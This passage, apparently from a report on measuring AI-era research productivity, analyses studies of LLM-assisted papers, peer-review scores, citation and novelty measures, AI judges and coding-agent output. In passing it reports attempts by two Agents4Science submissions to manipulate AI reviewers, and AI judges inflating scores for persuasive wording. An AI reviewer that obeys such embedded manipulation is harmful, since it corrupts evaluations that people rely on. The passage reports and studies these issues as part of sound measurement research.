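Kusumegi and colleagues used the Flesch reading-ease formula, which combines sentence length with syllables per word, to measure how complex each abstract's prose was. As a stand-in for quality, they checked whether preprints posted since the start of 2023 had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM help, but with a worse chance among LLM-assisted papers. This reversal appeared on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and remained after they controlled for month of posting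 and field. It also appeared with other features of the text, such as promotional language.

Publication within eighteen months is a crude measure of quality, since a good paper can spend that long in review. The study therefore repeated the analysis on all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, including rejected ones, using the scores from about 28,000 referee reports. Again, complex writing went with higher scores for papers written without LLM help and lower scores for assisted ones. This check matters most for machine learning because the papers come from that field and experts had read them.

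This result describes how complexity relates to quality within each group of papers, so it doesn't show which group is better on average. Suppose reviewers give unassisted papers an average of 4.8 when the prose is plain and 5.4 when it is complex, and give assisted papers 5.6 when it is plain and 5.0 when it is complex. Complexity then goes with higher scores in the unassisted papers and lower scores in the assisted ones. If each group is half plain and half complex, the assisted papers average 5.3 and the unassisted ones 5.1. The same reversal could occur if the assisted papers were worse on average.

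This is probably because complex prose used to take effort and skill to write, so the people who wrote it tended to be experienced or careful. With an LLM, authors with weak results can produce it just as easily, and may want it more. Reviewers can no longer use it to sort papers, and analysts can no longer use it to filter thin papers out of a count.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, compared the average ratings of LLM-assisted and other papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and 2025. Reviewers who showed no sign of using an LLM gave LLM-assisted papers an average rating of 4.15 and other papers 5.12. Reviewers who used one rated both groups higher, at 4.78 and 5.37, but still rated the assisted papers lower.

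That gap is large, but it is limited evidence about AI drafting for two reasons. First, Sharma and colleagues counted a paper as assisted only if they estimated that an LLM had produced more than 15% of its text, and just 3.31% of papers in the latest ICLR they covered met that threshold. The low scores therefore come from a small set of heavy users, while most authors who had an LLM polish a few paragraphs are in the comparison group. Second, Sharma and colleagues warn that less experienced authors may use LLMs more and write weaker papers for unrelated reasons. The data can't show whether an LLM made a good study worse or made a poor one presentable.

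### Real work that comes out sooner

Many researchers are slow to publish finished studies because they have to write them up in English. When an LLM removes that delay, it adds a result along with the paper. These researchers are also the fastest to take up AI drafting. After ChatGPT's release, the estimated share of AI-generated sentences in the biomedical papers that Liu and colleagues studied rose by 6.6 percentage points for first authors outside English-speaking countries and by 4.6 points for those inside them. Among the social scientists that Filimonovic and colleagues studied, the gains in peer-reviewed articles were largest for early-career researchers and for authors in countries whose languages are far from English.

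Filimonovic and colleagues also looked for the thin papers that easier writing should produce. They reasoned that taking on extra projects should lower the prestige of the weakest journal an author publishes in each year, and that taking extra care should raise the prestige of the strongest. Using journal rankings fixed at their 2019 values, they found that the average prestige of an author's journals rose by about 1%, while the highest in a year rose by 5% and the lowest fell by 3%.

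Researchers who publish more will tend to have a better best paper and a worse worst paper by chance alone. When the analysis held the number of papers constant, the improvement in the best papers remained, but the decline in the worst was no longer statistically significant. This is decent evidence against a flood of weak articles in social science journals. It is weaker evidence about arXiv, which doesn't require peer review. The way the study identifies AI users also favours prolific authors.

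Avasthi objects to treating fast output as suspect. She argues that work that goes from question to result in days is still human science as long as people choose the questions and judge the results. Her own essay shows why AI-text detectors can't determine whose ideas a text contains. She gave Claude her complaints and ideas, had it organise them into a post, argued with it, and revised the draft wherever she disagreed, so the argument is hers even though Claude wrote some of the prose.

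It is easier to judge how much more research the saved time would allow from hours than from paper counts. Scientists in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues reported saving nearly seven hours a week. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that would allow about 18% more papers of the same kind (45 ÷ 38). This is within the 7% to 25% range that remained after criticism of the estimates for arXiv authors, although the two figures come from different people and years.

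The real gain is probably smaller. Hall notes that the survey recruited its 637 scientists through online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users. He also quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking what the AI produced. If the seven hours don't already allow for this checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it has a little over five left, enough for about 13% more papers. In records of ChatGPT use, Liao and colleagues found that academics came back to clarify, check or revise the output after about a third of their requests, which also suggests that checking takes effort.

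Researchers may not be able to turn spare hours into finished studies. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 41% of scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. If a machine learning researcher is short of processors, more time for writing doesn't produce tested results, but it does make it easier to publish untested hypotheses from the growing backlog.

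Saved time can also have benefits that paper counts don't measure. The researcher in the illustration might spend the 20 days saved on each project running a stronger comparison or repeating an experiment with new data, and would still publish four papers, but better ones. Or the researcher might write the same four papers in 320 days and take the other 80 off. Output per hour would then rise by 25%, while output per researcher would stay the same.

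## Weighting output by quality

Paper counts miss the gain when researchers spend saved time on stronger experiments, and they overstate output when researchers split one study into three papers. Quality-weighted output, which weights each paper by its quality, should correct both errors. Analysts can choose from many weights, but most vary with the number of papers as well as their quality.

### Fixed and relative bars

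Suppose a group of researchers writes ten papers in a year, and two are good enough to change how other people work. The next year the same group writes fifteen papers with AI tools, and again two are that good. The paper count has risen 50%, but the number of papers that change how other people work is the same.

Analysts can't observe that bar directly, so they often use a relative one, such as acceptance at a conference or a place among the most-cited tenth:

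| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 10 | 15 | +50% |
| Papers above the fixed bar | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| Papers accepted at a constant rate of 20% | 2 | 3 | +50% |
| Papers in the most-cited tenth | 1 | 1.5 | +50% |

The last two rows rise only because the group wrote more papers. The third paper the conference accepts in the second year is one it would have rejected in the first. A relative standard can also hide real gains in quality. If the group wrote ten papers in each year and all of the second year's papers were better, the conference would still accept two.

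Adding up scores doesn't solve the problem. If the two good papers score 8 points each, the other eight 4 points each and the five extra papers 2 points each, the total rises 21%, from 48 to 58, because of the weakest papers. The mean falls from 4.8 to 3.9, although the group produced as much good work as before.

A relative bar, such as the most-cited tenth of a year's papers, works for comparing groups within that year. If heavy AI users write 30% of the papers but only 20% of the most-cited tenth, their papers are less likely than average to be highly cited by that measure, however many papers the field produced.

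### Citations and disruption

To weight papers by citations, an analyst counts the later papers that cite each one, usually within two to five years of its publication so that older papers have no advantage. A paper from 2025 won't have a two-year count until 2027.

Growth in the field inflates citation counts. Suppose every paper cites ten papers from the previous year. If the field publishes 1,000 papers a year, last year's papers average ten citations each. If it publishes 1,500 this year, they average 15, even though their quality hasn't changed. A threshold such as 100 citations therefore gets easier to reach as a field grows. Dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same age removes this inflation, but it only compares papers with others of their age, so citations can't provide a fixed standard for comparing years. AI tools may add to the distortion if they lengthen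 reference lists or keep suggesting the same famous papers.

Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* whether growth had diluted the impact of seven AI and language-processing conferences. They collected 60,406 long papers from 2014 to 2024 and divided the yearly growth factor of citations by that of accepted papers. If citations grow 20% while papers grow 50%, the result is 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8. The ratio equals one year's citations per paper divided by the previous year's, so a value below 1 means the average paper attracted fewer citations than the year before.

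They report that this measure declined at all seven conferences over the decade. At ICLR and NeurIPS it has stayed close to 1 since 2016. At AAAI, a broad AI conference, it fell below 1 after 2022. At EMNLP, a language-processing conference, it has settled below 1 in recent years. In eight of nine research areas, the measure was lower in years with more papers.

That last result is weak evidence that volume caused the decline, because any series that falls over time will correlate negatively with one that rises. The stable values at ICLR and NeurIPS are also weaker evidence of stable quality than Ma and colleagues suggest. If a conference and the literature that cites it grow at the same steady rate, citations per paper stay level even if quality changes.

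The calculation also has a problem, because a ratio of two growth factors can't be negative, yet Ma and colleagues report −1.2 for the language conference ACL in 2024 and −5.0 for the AI conference IJCAI in 2016. They may have divided percentage changes instead, which gives a negative value when a conference shrinks while its citations grow. If so, a large negative value could occur even when citations per paper rose.

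Disruption scores use citations to measure whether later work relies on a paper instead of its predecessors. The analyst gathers all later papers that cite the paper or any of its references, subtracts the number that cite both from the number that cite only the paper, and divides the result by the total. If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4.

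Longer reference lists lower the score. If four of those six authors also cite one of the older works, perhaps because an LLM suggested it, the score drops to (2 − 6) ÷ 10 = −0.4, even though the paper influenced the same people. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) note in *More of the same?* that critics have questioned the reported long decline in disruptiveness because the score is sensitive to citation inflation. With the common five-year window, papers from 2023 won't have a full score until 2028.

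### Acceptance and review scores

Conferences decide on papers within months. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, a rate of 24.52% that was "on par with that of previous years". ICLR accepted 5,355 of 19,525 submissions for 2026, or 27.4%. Both conferences' organisers believe they kept to the standards of earlier years. If so, the number of good papers has grown about as fast as submissions. But the acceptance rate can't confirm that, because it could be the same even if standards had fallen.

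The acceptance rate also depends on which submissions are counted. ICLR's rate was 27.4% with 5,042 withdrawn papers included, but 38.9% among the 13,763 submissions that received a decision. Authors often withdraw after poor reviews, so a wave of weak submissions could lower the rate that includes withdrawals while barely changing the other. A conference can also accept many more papers even as it becomes stricter. ACL's acceptance rate fell from 25.0% in 2015 to 19.6% in 2024, while its accepted papers rose from 173 to 865, according to Ma and colleagues.

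Review scores arrive sooner than decisions and also cover rejected papers. ICLR is the only venue where every submission has public scores and a decision, according to *Science or Slop?* (2026), a study of ways to measure poor AI-written papers. The study compares papers only within the same year because ICLR's rating scale has changed. After someone leaked the identities of authors and reviewers, ICLR reset every 2026 score to its value before the discussion with authors.

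Reviewers' use of AI affects the scores. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran his company's detector on the 2026 reviews and found that those with more AI involvement gave higher scores. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports average scores of 4.43 for LLM-written reviews and 4.13 for human ones. If a fifth of scores are 0.3 points too high, the overall average rises by only 0.06 points.

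The loss of information matters more. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) covers 8,015 ICLR 2026 submissions that had both human and AI reviews. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average score than a rejected one 82% of the time by human reviews and 71% of the time by AI reviews, where 50% would be chance. The organisers deciding on papers may have discounted reviews that looked AI-written, which would widen this gap. Sharma and colleagues found that reviews written entirely by an LLM give ratings so close together that they fail to separate good papers from bad. They also found that papers with the same reviewer scores were more likely to be accepted when an LLM helped write the summary recommendation, so AI use can also change the bar for acceptance.

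Newer data on AI-assisted submissions are consistent with the ICLR scores from 2024 and 2025. Emi found that 2026 submissions with more AI-generated text got worse reviews. About 9% of submissions were more than half AI text by his detector's estimate. According to NeurIPS, the same detector classed only 1% of ICLR 2026's accepted papers as AI-generated. This suggests that few heavily AI-written papers were accepted, though the two figures may use different thresholds.

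*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that 64% of ICLR 2026 submissions included a statement on AI use, so these findings again describe heavy users. It also cites Sharma and colleagues' finding that human reviewers rate weak papers lower when they contain detectable LLM text, but do not penalize strong papers for it. The AI-assisted papers in the weak group may be worse. But if reviewers are reacting to the style, review scores understate the quality of AI-assisted work, and weighting output by them would hide part of any real gain.

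### Novelty

One measure of a paper's novelty is how rarely earlier papers cited the same pairs of sources together. The score is available on publication, but longer reference lists create more chances for an unusual pair. A list of 20 references contains 190 pairs, and a list of 40 contains 780. An LLM that adds a few references from a distant field could make a routine paper look novel.

Text-based measures compare a paper's embedding with those of earlier papers. They are also available immediately. But as with Brand's abstracts, growth in the literature alone can make papers look less novel.

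Doron-Arad and Mossel avoided this by keeping the comparison set the same size. They searched CORE, a database of open-access research, for eight subjects including machine learning, and took 300 papers per subject for each year from 2015 to 2025. They compared 160-word passages from each paper with passages from 3,000 papers of the preceding five years. Two passages counted as a match if they were close in meaning and shared at least six substantial terms, but had no author in common and no identical run of five words.

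The average share of a paper's text that matched recent work rose 3.1-fold, from 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025. For machine learning alone, the rise was 3.4-fold, or 2.8-fold after filtering out generic passages. Few of the matched papers cited each other. An LLM classified 139 of the matched pairs from 2025 as expressing the same scientific idea, compared with about 26 a year in 2015–2020.

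The best-fitting start of the increase is 2021, so ChatGPT can't have started it. Doron-Arad and Mossel think LLMs plausibly sped up an existing trend, but they don't establish a cause. The machine learning sample is also not random, since it consists of the first 300 eligible search results each year. About three-quarters of the 2025 papers had no match, and weighting each paper by its share of unmatched text would lower that year's measured output by only about 1.3%.

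Safari and Babaei (2026), in *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT*, studied 13,847 articles published from 2020 to 2025 in 44 journals on information systems, a field that studies how organisations use computing. They measured each article's novelty as the distance between its title and abstract and those of the ten most similar articles from the previous two years, then converted the distances to a standard scale within each year. After 2022, the distances for articles whose first author worked in a country where English isn't dominant fell 0.176 standard deviations relative to the rest, or about 7 percentile points.

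Before 2023 those articles had been about 0.2 standard deviations more novel than the others, so the two groups mostly converged. Novelty is also scaled within each year, so the measure can't show whether it rose or fell in the field as a whole. Safari and Babaei didn't observe who used an LLM, and many articles published in 2023 must have been written before ChatGPT.

Both studies measure text, and an LLM can change a paper's wording without changing its ideas. If it rewrites an original result in the field's most common phrases, the paper's measured novelty falls. Text similarity is therefore more useful as a warning that papers may be becoming more alike than as a way to weight output by quality.

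### Expert ratings and AI judges

Expert raters can judge papers against a fixed, written standard. The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment of university research, grades work for originality, significance and rigour on a scale from one star to four stars ("world-leading"). But the REF runs only every several years, most recently in 2021, and its organisers deleted the scores of individual articles.

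Raters' standards can also drift, or they may judge each paper against the others they have just read. An analyst can limit this by mixing papers from several years, removing the dates and having the same people rate them all in one round. This takes months and a great deal of expert time.

Persuasive writing can still sway reviewers. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) studied 15,328 papers published in *Nature Communications* from 2016 to 2021 and their reviews. Reviewers disagreed more about the novelty of papers with stronger promotional language, but only when the papers were moderately novel. LLM-written promotion would probably distort reviews of these papers the most, though the data predate ChatGPT and include no rejected papers.

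AI judges are much cheaper. An analyst can use one frozen model with the same instructions to score papers from every year within days. These scores contain some information about quality. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three LLMs rated 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, and all gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones. Unlike the human reviewers, none of them separated the papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters.

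AI review scores also depend on the model. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT reproduced about half of the gap in human reviewers' scores between accepted and rejected ICLR papers, while the open model families Llama and Qwen showed almost no gap. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reported an average correlation of 0.48 among the scores of three AI reviewers at Agents4Science, a conference for AI-written papers. Two submissions to the conference contained attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers.

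Wording affects AI judges as well. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, had ChatGPT score the abstracts of about 99,000 journal articles from the REF. Abstracts with phrases that claim novelty scored 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on the four-star scale. Those articles may be more novel, but Kousha and Thelwall also describe experiments that changed only the writing. In one, researchers repeatedly paraphrased only the abstracts of 640 rejected manuscripts, and three LLMs then rated the full papers higher.

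Sensitivity to writing style is a serious flaw in an LLM judge used to measure change over time. If researchers polish their papers with LLMs more each year, a frozen judge may give higher scores when only the prose has changed. A judge may also recognise famous older papers from its training data, which would favour the earlier years. An analyst should check the judge against human ratings for every year, since agreement in 2022 is weak evidence of agreement in 2026.

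### Solved problems as a fixed yardstick

Solved open problems in mathematics are a much firmer measure of quality. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) found that researchers and AI systems had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months, more than in 1992–2025 combined. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November 2026 with the help of internal Claude models.

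AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half remain unproved after a century. At that rate, about 0.35 of 100 problems would be solved in six months. The estimate uses a different list of problems, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between 32 and 0.35 is large enough to allow for considerable error.

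Djbinder's count of solved math problems works as a measure because each problem has an exact statement, so the standard for solving it doesn't drop when more people write papers, and a proof settles it for good. A hundred thin papers on the Riemann hypothesis without a proof would have added nothing to the count.

The choice of problems can still distort such a count. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result for about 9% of them. According to OpenAI, 63% of the 372 results solve their problem in full, which is about 6% of all the problems posed. Without knowing how many problems the model tried, readers can't tell whether a higher count reflects a better model or a longer list of problems.

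The list of problems must also stay the same from one count to the next. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses LLMs to judge importance by comparing problems in pairs, and it keeps ranks fixed within an edition. If an analyst switched to each new edition and solved problems dropped out, every count would start from a new set of problems. The analyst also needs a rule for partial solutions, because 243 of the 500 problems in the October 6, 2026 edition had solved subcases.

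A fixed list of problems can also run out. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes a writer who worries that people are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". The count also measures outcomes for a whole field, so dividing 32 by the number of mathematicians would be a poor measure of the typical mathematician's output, because a few people and company-run AI systems can produce many of the solutions.

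Machine learning has nothing as firm. Its typical claim is that one method beats another, but this may depend on the data, the computing budget and how carefully the authors tuned each method, and a later study can reverse it. The closest model for a quality measure may be Epoch AI's *open problems*, a set of unsolved mathematical problems for which a program can check any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can check a proposed grid almost instantly, though finding one is hard.

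A machine learning version would list goals in advance, such as training a language model to a given error rate with a tenth of the computation the best current method needs. Organisers would keep the test data secret and rerun the submitted code. They should limit computation by arithmetic operations, because a time limit would let faster chips count as better research. The yearly score would be the number of goals met. Chan and colleagues proposed compute efficiency, which applies the same idea on a continuous scale.

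Scoring output against a list of goals would miss much of the field, including theory and work on why models behave as they do. Researchers would also pursue the listed goals at the expense of others. But it would still be hard to raise the score by writing more papers.

### Measures to report together

No single weight is both quick and fixed, so an analyst of machine learning output should publish several measures side by side:

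| Measure | How to compute it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per author | Fractional counting, dated by first version | Weeks |
| Share of papers above a fixed bar | Experts rate a random sample with years mixed and dates removed | Months |
| Good papers per author | The first measure multiplied by the second | Months |
| AI users' share of accepted or highly cited papers | Compared with their share of all papers from the same year | Months for acceptance, years for citations |
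| Similarity to recent work | Matched text against a fixed-size sample of earlier papers | Weeks |
| Goals met | A list fixed in advance, or compute efficiency | A year or more |

The expert ratings take the most work, but the sample can be fairly small. In the invented example, the share of good papers fell from 20% to 13.3%. An analyst would need ratings for about 490 papers from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large. If two experts each spent an hour on every paper, comparing two years would take about 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year. An AI judge could then rate more papers, as long as it agreed with the experts equally well in both years.

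The third measure, good papers per author, is the closest to research productivity. Suppose output per author rises from 0.50 to 0.75 papers while the share of papers above the quality bar falls from 20% to 13.3%. Good papers per author then stay at 0.10, and the whole increase is in weaker papers. If the share stays at 20%, good papers per author rise 50%, to 0.15.

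## Output per head in code, company research and patents

Machine learning researchers do much of their work in code, which leaves a more detailed record than papers do. GitHub, the main site where developers store and share software, records the date and author of every change. An analyst can follow a project from the first line of code to the finished product and see where AI tools stop making much difference. Companies keep similar records on their own staff but publish little of them.

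### From lines of code to releases

A developer saves work in commits, which are small bundles of related changes. Commits go into a pull request, which colleagues review and then merge into the shared code. From time to time the team packages the project as a release, a numbered version that people can install.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimated how AI tools changed output at each of these stages, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It covered autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; supervised agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on a task independently and return a pull request. The event study matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active in the same week one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison group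 because many were using AI tools without leaving a public trace.

The table shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to each developer's earlier output:

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
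| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

The figures usually quoted from this study, a 180% rise in coding activity and a 30% rise in releases from using AI, are both sums of separate estimates. The autocomplete estimates come from people who subscribed in 2022 and the agent estimates mostly from people who started in 2025, so nobody in the data went from no AI to all three tools.

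The averages also give every developer equal weight. Someone who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as someone who goes from 20 to 60, and the gains were much larger among occasional contributors. For the most active quarter of developers, with more than 20 commits a week, the gains were 21%, 62% and 7%, which add up to 90%. That total is probably a better guide to researchers who program every day.

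Developers may try a new tool just as they get busy, which would inflate the estimated gains. For several of the agents, the adoption date is the first public trace of use, much as the studies of writing used an author's first flagged paper. To reduce this bias, Demirer and colleagues chose comparison developers who had opened a pull request on the matching date. They also ran placebo tests on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but Docker, which packages software to run on any machine, had a lasting effect of 23%. Even if all of that 23% were bias, most of the 109% gain from supervised agents would remain.

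The estimate for releases is weaker. A percentage gain needs a starting value above zero, so the analysis drops everyone who had published no release in the eleven weeks before adoption. The commit analysis includes 17,346 Claude Code adopters, but the release analysis includes only 2,800 of them. The estimated 30% gain therefore applies only to people who were already releasing software, and excludes anyone whose first release came after they got an agent.

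### Why the gains shrink

Each stage of software development needs human work that the previous stage can't replace. Someone has to check that the code does what it should, fit it into the project and decide when a version is ready. If a developer produces twice as much code but has no more time to check it, the extra code stays unchecked.

Demirer and colleagues put this into a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. Suppose output at one stage rises by a factor A while human effort at the next stage stays the same. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

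(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 is the weight on the previous stage's output and the 0.25 is the weight on human effort. The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that neither input can easily stand in for the other. Autocomplete raised lines of code by a factor of 3.28. Applying the formula five times gives the first column below, and the last column shows what the same formula implies if code were free and unlimited:

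| Stage | Predicted gain | Observed gain | Predicted gain with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% | 59% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% | 20% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% | 9% |

On this model, in 2022 a tool that only writes code had already raised releases almost as much as it could. Supervised agents increased files, commits and pull requests more than the formula predicts, presumably because they also help with later steps, such as running tests and summarising changes. The model is crude, since it assumes that every stage works the same way, but it explains why lines of code can rise seventeenfold while releases rise by 30%.

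These estimates cover tools and models up to early 2026. The gain among early users of Claude Code rose sharply when a stronger model came out in November 2025, so later figures for every stage are probably higher. Demirer and colleagues also expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as agents take over more of the later stages.

Brand, who used the study as a starting point for his own analysis of papers, notes that releasing software is often not the end of the process either, because people still have to use it. Demirer and colleagues checked this in app stores. Apple's store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed about level. Downloads of new apps on Google's store also stayed level, and downloads of new Chrome extensions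 fell.

The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps mostly fail to reach users. That seems right, but they go too far in ruling out any benefit from better-matched niche apps. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number that found a small audience still rose by a third (2 × 14 ÷ 21 = 1.33). Users' attention is also fixed, so total use could stay flat even if the new apps were better than the old ones. Citations have a similar weakness as a measure of papers.

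Counting the code published with papers raises a different problem, because sharing habits have changed. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. A researcher who wrote the same number of empirical papers in both years would, on average, have released code with about five times as many of them in 2024. The rise began long before LLMs, and Brand's data on code links show no break after ChatGPT.

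### A company that ordered a doubling

GitHub's public records miss most commercial work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced a target for engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months with the help of AI. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

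Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise.

He and colleagues estimated how much of the doubling came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same months. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It dates each person's adoption from the tools' own usage logs, which is much better than guessing AI use from vocabulary. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept growing with use. The main estimate is a gain of 46% at the level of use in April 2026, about half of the raw doubling when both are measured in logarithms.

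The other half is growth that the whole company shared. AI may also have caused some of it, since everyone got better models and faster automated reviews at about the same time.

Even the 46% is uncertain. When He and colleagues compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, two methods gave an average effect of 14% to 18%, with weak or no statistical significance. They argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. But their main method is biased upward, because it counts a month without recorded AI use as a month without AI, even for someone who had already adopted it. A developer who was away for most of a month would probably submit few pull requests and record no AI use, which would make AI look more helpful than it was. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code, so few active colleagues who weren't using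 AI can have remained for comparison.

A public target can lead people to split their work into smaller pieces, but He and colleagues found no sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output. Pull requests that fix bugs grew faster than those that add features, though, and without records of what each fix repaired, nobody can tell how many of them corrected AI-written code. The gain was 44% in code projects started since 2022 and a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. Research code is often new, so the first figure may be more relevant to machine learning, but the company sells customer support software and its staff were not doing research.

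The stable share of reverted changes is only weak evidence that quality held up, because fewer people were looking for mistakes, and a flaw that nobody notices doesn't lead to a revert. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews took over much of the reviewing.

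The same thing seems to be happening at AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human review comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for pull requests with traces of AI use and by 54% for the rest. The second group probably contains a lot of AI-written code that left no trace, which would help explain why its decline was nearly as large.

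Output per developer doesn't account for the cost of the mandate. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or from under $2 to about $19 per pull request. That was still cheap compared with an engineer's salary.

### Code figures from AI companies

AI companies prefer to report how much of their code AI writes. Alphabet told investors in early 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code, according to Chan and colleagues. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing almost all their coding over to AI.

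The share of code that AI writes doesn't determine output per engineer. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If AI now writes 50 of those lines and the engineer writes the other 50, the AI share is 50% and output hasn't changed. If the engineer still writes 100 lines and AI adds another 100, the AI share is also 50%, but output has doubled.

The share also depends heavily on how someone measures it:

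| Code | Measure of AI use | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| All public commits on GitHub, early 2026 | Claude Code named as author or co-author | Over 5% |
| Public code of 224 organisations, mid-2026 | Any traceable AI use in a pull request | 17% |
| New code at Google, early 2026 | Company's own figure | 50% |
| The company in He and colleagues' study, April 2026 | Company's own label on pull requests | About 90% |

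Public traces of AI use give a minimum estimate of how much code AI writes, because developers often commit AI-written code under their own names. A company's label for AI-written pull requests can overstate or understate AI's share, since a pull request may carry the label whether AI wrote one function or all of them.

Better figures still wouldn't measure research progress per head. Google's new code includes code for maps, advertising and email, and most of the engineers who write it don't do machine learning research. For those who do, computing power may limit the number of experiments however fast they code. A team might use the saved time to find bugs before wasting a run, but a count of lines or pull requests wouldn't show that.

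Demirer and colleagues had a natural final stage to measure because software has users. The closest equivalent inside an AI company is a better model, but thousands of people share the credit for each one. Epoch AI's estimates of the engineering time behind changes to Codex are closer to a useful measure than raw code volume, but they cover only one product's code.

In their own safety rules, the companies judge AI by its contribution to research rather than by code volume. Anthropic's policy of early 2026 set a threshold for AI systems that could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. OpenAI's equivalent threshold is a model as useful as giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Applying either rule requires a judgment about the pace of research, and a company could double its merged code without coming near the threshold.

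Chan and colleagues also warn about selective reporting. Companies with strong results have reasons to publish them, such as attracting customers and recruits, while those with weak results can stay quiet. Companies that sell coding agents can also use a high AI share to advertise their products.

### Papers per employee

At the leading AI companies, the number of papers per employee has very little to do with research productivity.

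Companies choose what to publish, so their papers per researcher can stay the same while their research output grows. Suppose a laboratory's researchers finish 100 studies in one year and publish 60. The next year, with better tools, they finish 200 but again publish 60, because the company considers more of the studies valuable to competitors. The leading companies have become more secretive about some subjects. Chan and colleagues note that many of them stopped disclosing the computing power behind their models' main training runs in 2024.

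*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of papers at top AI conferences with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. It notes that companies were not necessarily doing less research, since major reports such as those on Meta's LLaMA and OpenAI's GPT-4 were never published at a conference. The number of company-funded conference papers may well have kept rising too. A fall from 11% to 9% would leave that number unchanged if the conferences grew by 22% over those two years, and the five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied grew by an average of about 26% a year between 2014 and 2024.

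Preprints include some of the work that conference papers leave out. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) used a language model to sort cs.AI papers from arXiv, 12,520 from 2021 and 44,832 from 2025, into academic, industry and mixed. Universities still produce the most papers. Far fewer papers have both company and university authors than would be expected if authors teamed up at random. Because the category grew so fast, a company that posted the same number of papers every year would have seen its share fall by 72%, so share is again a poor measure of a company's output.

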